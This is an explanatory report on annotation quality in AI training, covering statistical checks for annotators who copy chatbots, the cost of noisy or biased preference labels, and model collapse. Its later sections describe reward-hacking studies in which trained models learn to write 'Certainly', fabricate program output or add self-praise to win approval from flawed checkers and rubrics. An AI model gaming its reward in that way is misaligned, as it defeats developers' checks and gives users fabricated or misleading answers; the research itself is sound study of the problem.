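Suppose two careful annotators are labeling comments as toxic or not, and the buyer's model has called all of these comments toxic, but only half really are. Each annotator is independently right 90% of the time. They agree on the same comment 82% of the time, because both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time. Each says "toxic" half the time, so their labels for two different comments match 50% of the time by chance. Their score is 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32.

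An annotator who copies the buyer's model labels every comment in this group "toxic". A careful colleague gives that label to half of them, so the two agree 50% of the time, as they would by chance. The copier therefore scores 0 for agreement beyond chance, the same as someone who clicks at random.

The subtraction is needed because some answers are common. If 5% of comments were toxic, an annotator who always answered "not toxic" would agree with a careful annotator 86% of the time, while two careful annotators would agree 82% of the time. Subtracting the agreement on mismatched comments brings the first annotator's score to 0. For ratings on a scale, the method also treats two different answers as agreeing if they appear together on the same item more often than expected by chance.

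#### The assumptions

In the example, the annotator copied the same model the buyer used. If the annotator instead uses a different chatbot, one that labels 70% of these comments correctly, the annotator agrees with a careful colleague on 66% of shared comments and 50% of mismatched ones. The resulting score is 0.16, which is above 0 but half the careful annotator's score. If two annotators both use this chatbot and get identical answers, they agree with each other on 100% of shared comments and 50% of mismatched ones, so they score 0.50, higher than the careful pair.

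Zhang and colleagues prove that the method works against simple cheating, such as copying a chatbot or guessing on some items. The main condition is that, after allowing for the buyer's model, two careful people's answers are more closely related than a chatbot's answers are to a person's, or than two copied sets of answers are to each other. Protecting against every possible strategy is much harder, because the buyer's labels must then account for nearly everything that the annotators' chatbots share with the truth and with one another.

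The researchers checked these conditions with five language models and two human-labelled datasets. One was 3,459 social media comments, each labelled by five Mechanical Turk workers as hateful, offensive or toxic, and the other was 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers, labelled by people on Prolific. The stricter condition did not hold. Even when the researchers ran the same model several times, its answers still shared something that another run of that model didn't explain.

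The weaker condition held when the buyer used the same model as the cheats, except in the preference data. There, two sets of GPT-4 labels were slightly more closely related than two people's labels, even after controlling for a third set of GPT-4 labels. If most annotators on such a project used GPT-4, they could outscore the honest ones.

#### The tests

Nobody knew which of the original annotators had cheated, so Zhang and colleagues treated them all as honest and replaced some with simulated cheats. Up to 20% copied a model, up to 20% guessed, and up to 20% nearly always gave the most common label. The table covers the tests in which the copiers used GPT-4. It shows the chance that a randomly chosen original annotator scored higher than a randomly chosen cheat, so a value of 0.50 is no better than chance.

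| Task | Plain agreement | Agreement minus mismatched agreement | The same, after sorting by the buyer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful or not | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive or not | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic or not | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preferred chatbot answer | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

For the three judgements about comments, subtracting chance agreement accounts for most of the improvement. The buyer's model adds only one or two points there, but much more for preference labels. In Zhang and colleagues' example, GPT-4's labels were at first more closely related to a human expert's labels than another expert's were, so a measure based only on agreement would have favoured an annotator who copied GPT-4.

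The new method was also more consistent. Results on the preference data varied with the mix of cheats. In the worst tenth of trials, plain agreement scored 0.40 or below, meaning it usually ranked cheats above honest people. The corresponding figure for the new method was 0.77.

A score of 0.85 still means the cheat ranks higher in 15% of pairings. Some of the original annotators scored below the average cheat, perhaps because they had hard items or cheated themselves. A vendor could reasonably use the score to decide whose work to examine first, but it would be poor grounds for dismissing anyone.

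#### When the method fails

The method assumes that human judgement is the standard. If a chatbot is better than people at a factual task, agreement between annotators that the chatbot's answers don't explain may come from a shared mistake, and the method would reward them for it. It also can't yet distinguish an annotator who uses a chatbot to think more carefully from one who copies it, a problem Zhang and colleagues leave for future work.

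Annotators can defeat this check by mixing their own judgement with a chatbot's, for example by answering "toxic" whenever either of them would. Zhang and colleagues consider this unrealistic because it takes as much effort as honest work. But many annotators may do something similar by thinking about each item and consulting a chatbot when unsure.

The buyer also has to guess which chatbot annotators use. Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating the score with several models and keeping each annotator's lowest result, since someone who copies one of those models should score low when it is used. When copiers are rare or all use different chatbots, an older statistical method that estimates each annotator's error rate can do as well or better. On the preference data, with simulated copiers using GPT-3.5, the older method scored 0.96 and the new one 0.91.

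Running the buyer's model on half the items was usually enough to improve on the version of the check that didn't use the model. A bigger obstacle for commercial projects is that several people must label the same items. If a vendor gives each long task to one annotator, there are no other labels to compare theirs with, and a second label may cost more than having someone review the first.

### Filtering the preferences of ordinary users

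Developers also collect preferences from unpaid users, who sometimes see two answers to their question and click the one they prefer. Users know what they wanted, but many may click without reading. Gold questions are of little use here, because the developer doesn't choose what users ask and can't make them answer the same question twice.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose taking the two answers from different models, one known to be stronger. A user who reads carefully should choose the stronger model's answers more often than one who clicks at random. Their formula is:

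chance of choosing the stronger model = 0.5 + attentiveness × (w − 0.5)

Here w is how often careful people prefer the stronger model, and attentiveness runs from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full care. Engineers or language experts can estimate w by labelling a few dozen comparisons. If w is 74%, then in 50 comparisons a fully attentive user would choose the stronger model about 37 times, and a random clicker about 25 times. Someone who pays attention half the time would choose it about 31 times. Chance often moves the count by three or four, so this user is hard to tell from either extreme, and the method works better when the developer has many choices from each user.

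Cai and Li simulated 400 users who each chose between two answers 50 times, then trained a model on the choices of the 80% who seemed most attentive. When the better of the two models supplying the answers won 74% of comparisons, the trained model beat its starting version 64% of the time, compared with 60% when they used everyone's choices. When both answers came from the same model, each had a 50% chance of winning and filtering made no difference, because careful users and random clickers then behave alike. A very large gap between the models causes another problem, since the rejected answers can be too weak for the trained model to learn much from them.

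The simulated users behaved as the formula assumes, with a reward model standing in for careful judgement, so the test doesn't show how well the method works on real people. The simplest version also assumes that w is the same for everyone. A user who writes poetry may honestly prefer the model that is weaker at mathematics, and the filter would count this as inattention. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or accounting for what they ask.

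Their method checks for random clicking, so it offers little protection against undisclosed model use. A paid annotator who asked a good chatbot to choose between the answers would probably favour the stronger model and so look highly attentive.

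## How flawed labels change the trained model

Some bad labels get past the checks, and the sixth premise of the charge is that they make the trained model worse. The harm depends largely on whether the errors are random, and so partly cancel out, or tend in the same direction.

### The cost of random errors

Suppose that a share p of careful people prefer answer A to answer B, and that annotators give the opposite of the careful answer, at random, on a share e of labels. Then:

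share of labels for A = p × (1 − e) + (1 − p) × e

Subtracting one half from both sides and rearranging gives:

share of labels for A − 0.5 = (1 − 2e) × (p − 0.5)

If a share e of the labels is wrong, the errors multiply A's lead over an even split by 1 − 2e. For example, if 60% of people prefer A and a quarter of the labels are wrong, A gets 55% of the labels. A still wins, but its lead falls from 10 points to 5.

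A smaller lead is harder to tell from luck. In a close comparison with n labels, chance typically moves the result by about 0.5 ÷ √n. To keep the lead equally clear of chance, a developer has to increase the data by:

data needed = 1 ÷ (1 − 2e)²

If every label is correct, it takes about 100 labels for a 10-point lead to be twice the typical effect of chance. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, it takes about 400. Developers often buy only one label per pair of answers, but the reward model learns from many pairs that differ in similar ways, so the same calculation applies to the number of pairs.

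| Share of labels that are wrong | Signal left | Data needed, compared with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times |
| 25% | 50% | 4 times |
| 30% | 40% | 6.25 times |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times |
| 45% | 10% | 100 times |

If annotators on a project are wrong 25% of the time and a fifth of them stop reading and click at random, that fifth will be wrong half the time. The project's error rate rises to 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 50% = 30%, and the data needed rises from 4 times to 6.25 times the amount needed with error-free labels. If that fifth instead copy a chatbot that is wrong 20% of the time, the error rate falls from 25% to 24%, and the data needed falls from 4 times to 3.7 times.

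If labels cost a dollar each, a developer who would need 100,000 perfect labels would have to spend $400,000 to get the same result from the original annotators' imperfect ones. Random clicking would raise that to $625,000, while using the chatbot would lower it to about $370,000. A critic therefore can't show that undisclosed model use does harm by pointing to random error alone, and needs evidence that the chatbot is wrong more often than the people it replaced or that its errors are biased in one direction.

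In 2024, Gao and colleagues tested how random labelling errors affect a trained model. They used direct preference optimisation to train T5-Large, which has 770 million parameters and is very small by today's standards, to summarise Reddit posts and give helpful replies in conversation. To know which labels were wrong, they treated the scores of a larger reward model as the truth. They then introduced errors in three ways: flipping labels at random, making mistakes more likely when two answers had similar scores, and adding random error to each answer's score before comparing the scores. They counted how often the trained model's answers beat those of the starting model.

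All three kinds of error did similar harm. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, another 10 percentage points of errors lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Even with 45% of labels wrong, the trained model beat the starting model more than half the time. At 50%, where the labels contain no information, training made the model worse.

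The formula predicts roughly this shape, because the data needed climbs slowly at first and then very fast as errors increase. It also means that careless annotators do more harm when the rest of the data is already noisy. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, a 2026 paper, still cites Gao and colleagues for the estimate that 20% to 40% of preference pairs are usually noisy. Adding five percentage points of errors raises the data needed by less than half if the error rate starts at 20%, but quadruples it if the rate starts at 40%. Some of those "errors" are honest differences of opinion, so a developer may not know which end of the range its data is at.

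Gao and colleagues also tried discarding the pairs whose winner was least certain. This helped when mistakes were concentrated in close calls, even though it removed more than half the data, but not when labels were flipped at random. A developer would find this filtering harder, because the researchers measured certainty with the reward model that supplied their correct answers.

### Errors that lean the same way

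None of the three kinds of error in that experiment favoured a particular sort of answer. Suppose instead that 75% of people prefer the shorter of two answers, and that some annotators submit the choice of a chatbot that always picks the longer one. If m is the share of labels from the chatbot, then:

share of labels for the shorter answer = 0.75 × (1 − m)

This falls below half once m passes one third. The table compares the chatbot with the same number of random clicks.

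| Share of labels replaced | Labels for the shorter answer, chatbot | Labels for the shorter answer, random clicks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| 20% | 60% | 70% |
| One third | 50% | 67% |
| 40% | 45% | 65% |

When more than a third of the labels come from annotators who always pick the longer answer, the reward model can learn that people prefer long answers, and training then makes the language model write more of them. More labels from the same annotators would only reinforce this error. Random clicks don't reverse the result, and even if they replaced every label, they would produce only a tie.

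The chatbot distorts the reward model even when it supplies less than a third of the labels. When it supplies 20%, the shorter answer's lead in the Bradley-Terry formula drops from 1.1 points to 0.4. A long answer then needs only a small advantage elsewhere, such as a more confident tone, to score higher.

Few chatbots would pick the longer answer every time, though. If this one did so 60% of the time, it would have to supply more than 71% of the labels to flip the majority. Annotators may also use different chatbots, whose leanings partly cancel out. But many models share some leanings, including the preference for their own answers that researchers have found in models. Annotators with too little time to check facts might also all favour whichever answer looks more thorough, and the reward model would learn that preference just as readily.

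*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested both kinds of error by corrupting Anthropic's preference data, either at random or according to length so that the labels favoured shorter answers, and training Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on the results. Once length-dependent flips reached 20%, a training method designed to cope with noisy labels did worse than ordinary direct preference optimisation. Correcting for random errors when the real errors favour one kind of answer may therefore be worse than making no correction. The paper's own method did better, with performance declining gradually as errors increased.

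### Newer tests with wrong answer keys

Much of the recent evidence comes from training with checkable tasks. Here a flawed label is a wrong answer key or a bad test, which can reject a correct attempt (a false negative) or reward an incorrect one (a false positive). *Rate or Fate?*, a January 2026 paper, calculates the signal that is left as:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

If both rates equal e, J is 1 − 2e, as before. When J is above zero, the model learns more slowly. At zero it learns nothing, and below zero it learns to give wrong answers. In the paper's experiments on programming tasks with artificial errors, learning changed direction at zero, as predicted.

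Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of such errors. In one, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of its training questions, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, which the formula doesn't explain. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. They also warn that the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from Alibaba's Qwen family, and few used models above 32 billion parameters.

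#### Real human mistakes

Zhu and Kang's experiment in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) comes closest to testing the sixth premise, because it used larger models and real human mistakes. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions about databases with the SQL queries that should answer them. One researcher proposed corrections and another checked them, and they found mistakes in 372 examples (62%).

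They then trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original examples and on the corrected ones. They tested the models on questions that another group had already corrected. Accuracy was 5.7% to 12.1% lower after training on the originals. An algorithm designed to compensate for wrong labels gave no consistent improvement.

So human labelling errors can make even a large model worse. The experiment doesn't show why the original annotators made those errors. Zhu and Kang blame ambiguous questions and the need to understand the data behind each query, which could cause a well-paid annotator with plenty of time to make mistakes too. An error rate of 62% is also extreme, and a vendor whose shorter deadlines added a few percentage points of errors would presumably do much less damage.

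#### Mistakes that a model already makes

In another experiment, Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,769 mathematics problems, using the model's own wrong answers as the answer key. Earlier work had reported that training on such answers did little harm, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the answers it treated as wrong were correct. With those removed, accuracy was 8.5% to 10% lower than after training on correct answers, depending on the test. The loss was smaller when fewer answers were wrong, falling to 1.5% when a tenth were wrong.

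On average, the model earned 149% more reward from its own mistakes than from correct answers, because it already tended to make those mistakes. Training therefore reinforced its errors and did little to encourage different answers. When the researchers allowed it several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer problems than it had before training.

Undisclosed model use could have a similar effect. If an annotator copies an answer key from a chatbot that resembles the developer's model, the key's mistakes will often be ones the developer's model also makes. Mistakes a person makes from tiredness are less likely to match. But no one in this experiment was an annotator, and it is only a guess that copied answers would overlap this much with the trained model's mistakes.

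Random errors can do at least as much harm as systematic ones. When Zhu and Kang trained a model with random numbers as the answer key, it ended up worse than before training. A random number is almost never the right answer to a mathematics problem, while a random choice between two answers is right half the time.

#### Why the error rate can mislead

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to add and subtract long decimals, using a checker that made planned mistakes. Random mistakes mostly delayed learning. When the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models started using the word, the checker soon approved nearly everything, and progress stopped early. When the accepted word was "python", the models began writing what looked like program code and its output, with made-up results. According to Gupta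 and Joshi, accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker.

The words had different effects because each came with different habits. A model can write "Certainly" and still do the sum properly, but the models wrote imitation code instead of working out the answer. Some words had no effect because the models rarely used them to begin with and so never learned to exploit them.

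A developer who judges a batch only by its error rate can be misled. In another result, a checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer made fewer mistakes at the start than one that accepted them on both sides. It still produced worse models, probably because it pushed them to aim consistently too high or too low.

Using a correct checker in one of every ten training steps was enough to restore most of the progress in the milder cases, but preventing collapse required using it in every second step. The tasks were arithmetic and the errors were invented for the study, so these proportions won't carry over to real projects.

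### Flawed rubrics

A flawed rubric, like a bad checker, affects every attempt a model makes at a task. In Zhu and Kang's database experiment, a model made 16 attempts at each question in each of ten passes through the data, so one wrong answer key could mis-score 160 attempts. A single wrong preference label usually has less effect because labels on similar pairs outweigh it. Over many attempts, the model can also learn to satisfy a rubric's easy criteria without doing the task well, which researchers call reward hacking.

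*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, 2026) distinguishes two ways grading with a rubric can go wrong. The model that applies the rubric may make mistakes, or the rubric may leave out something important. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions and had a panel of three stronger models check the grading.

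With a weak grader, the model increasingly received credit for criteria it hadn't met. The panel unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited criteria early in the medical training and 65% by the end. With a strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak grader's typical mistakes were accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion and crediting a claim that the answer never stated.

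A stronger grader didn't fix the flaws in the rubrics. After medical training with that grader, judges who used the rubrics preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but the same kind of judges without the rubrics preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. This is probably because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out. The judges were all models and could share blind spots.

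Software generated these rubrics, so a low-paid annotator didn't cause the flaw. Careful experts can produce a milder version. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the rubrics physicians wrote for HealthBench, a medical test, put 76.1% of their weight on things to include. Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing every way an answer could mislead.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with a deliberately flawed grader, which gave a bonus for a particular feature, such as certain words or self-praise. The model exploited the flaw in six of eight settings, after 68 to 478 training steps. In the worst medical case, with a bonus for self-praise, its HealthBench score fell from 42.8 to 36.1, while the same training without the bonus raised it to 47.4. The model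 found a flaw sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers.

A developer that stops training early may miss the damage. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that hacking sets in late. It proposes leaving out a random selection of criteria at each step so that the model can't rely on a fixed template. Improving the rubrics also helps. In *RubricArmor* (2026), researchers used several methods to generate rubrics for 2,000 user requests and trained three models on each set of rubrics. The paper's improved rubrics gave the best results on 13 of 15 combinations of model and measure.

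One flawed rubric probably does more harm than one flawed preference label, but none of these experiments compared them directly. Rubrics usually apply to a single task, so one odd omission among thousands may not matter much, but an omission that recurs is more dangerous. If 100 nurses write their own rubrics, they will probably forget different things, whereas if they all let the same chatbot write the draft, its omissions could appear in all 100 rubrics and repeatedly reinforce the same bad habit in the model.

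### Model collapse

Some critics fear that if models keep learning from text that other models wrote, each generation could lose some of the variety and accuracy of the one before. The best-known paper on this is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*.

When models train on text written by earlier models, rare features of the original human text disappear first. Suppose one human text in 100 uses an unusual dialect, and a model that has learned this proportion writes 100 new texts. There is a 37% chance that none of them uses the dialect (0.99¹⁰⁰). If none does, the next model can't learn the dialect unless the developer also trains it on the human texts.

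Opinions differ on how likely collapse is in practice. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions of the term in 28 papers. Under some, a model must become useless, while under others it need only do slightly worse than if it had been trained on human data. They point out that many alarming results assume developers discard all earlier data in each round, which real developers don't do. But they take the loss of rare cases seriously. In one experiment they describe, researchers repeatedly trained a small language model on its own output. Its errors on real text rose at first, then settled at 12.5% to 50% above those of the first model.

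Later work mostly supports the view that human data prevents model collapse. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, training stays stable once the ratio of human to machine-made data passes a threshold. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable without human data, but cites a similar proof that enough human data keeps models stable. However, *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a theoretical result that as little as 0.1% machine-made data can stop a model from improving. These findings conflict less than they seem to, since a model that has stopped improving can still be a good one.

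Annotators can introduce machine-made text into training data unnoticed. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) gives crowd workers' annotations as an example of human data that already contains such text. This weakens the remedy of keeping a safe share of human data, because a developer can't do that without knowing which data is human. If a developer believes half its demonstrations are human, but annotators took a third of that half from a chatbot, the true share is 33%.

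Annotators' undisclosed use of models is more likely to cause a gradual loss of unusual styles and viewpoints than model collapse. That loss is a particular concern when a developer has paid for human demonstrations to get variety. Collapse is less likely because developers already use models openly to write most demonstrations, and they select which ones to keep. Preference labels carry less risk because they contain no text for the next model to imitate.

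### Ratings that test a model without training it

Some flawed labels never enter training. Google says the ratings from GlobalLogic's annotators are not used for training. Tangermann, in *It Turns Out That Google's AI Is Being Trained by an Army*, quotes Google describing their work as "external feedback on our products".

Ratings that a company never trains on can still affect its model by influencing which version it releases. Suppose 54% of people would prefer a new version to the old one, and Google collects 1,000 ratings. With no errors, the old version would come out ahead by chance less than 1% of the time. If 30% of the ratings are wrong at random, the new version's expected share drops to 51.6%, and the old version comes out ahead about 16% of the time. The company could then reject an improvement because of bad ratings.

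Wrong answer keys cause the same trouble in automated tests. The original version of the database test that Zhu and Kang used had mistakes in 161 of its 498 questions. A developer using it would have marked some models down for correct answers and others up for incorrect ones.

### Tracing a fault back to an annotator

None of these experiments links a fault in a released chatbot to annotators' pay, their deadlines or their undisclosed use of models. Researchers planted most of the errors themselves, and where they used real human mistakes, they didn't know the conditions people had worked under. Press reports don't make this connection either. Tangermann notes that Gemini still makes things up, but doesn't link any particular mistake to a rushed or badly paid annotator.

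Outsiders would find it hard to link a fault in a released model to flawed labels. A false claim about medicine, for example, could come from the text the model was first trained on, a bad label or a badly written rubric. To find the cause, a developer would need to know how annotators had produced each label, then train a second copy of the model without the suspect labels and see whether the fault disappeared. Vendors hold some of the necessary records, such as task times and screen monitoring, and developers hold the training data and the computers.

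A planned comparison would be easier. A developer could give two similar groups of annotators the same 10,000 tasks, allowing one group 15 minutes per task and the other 30. The developer could then train a copy of the same model on each set of labels and have independent experts compare the results without knowing which was which. A third group could use a chatbot openly, to show what effects hidden chatbot use might have.
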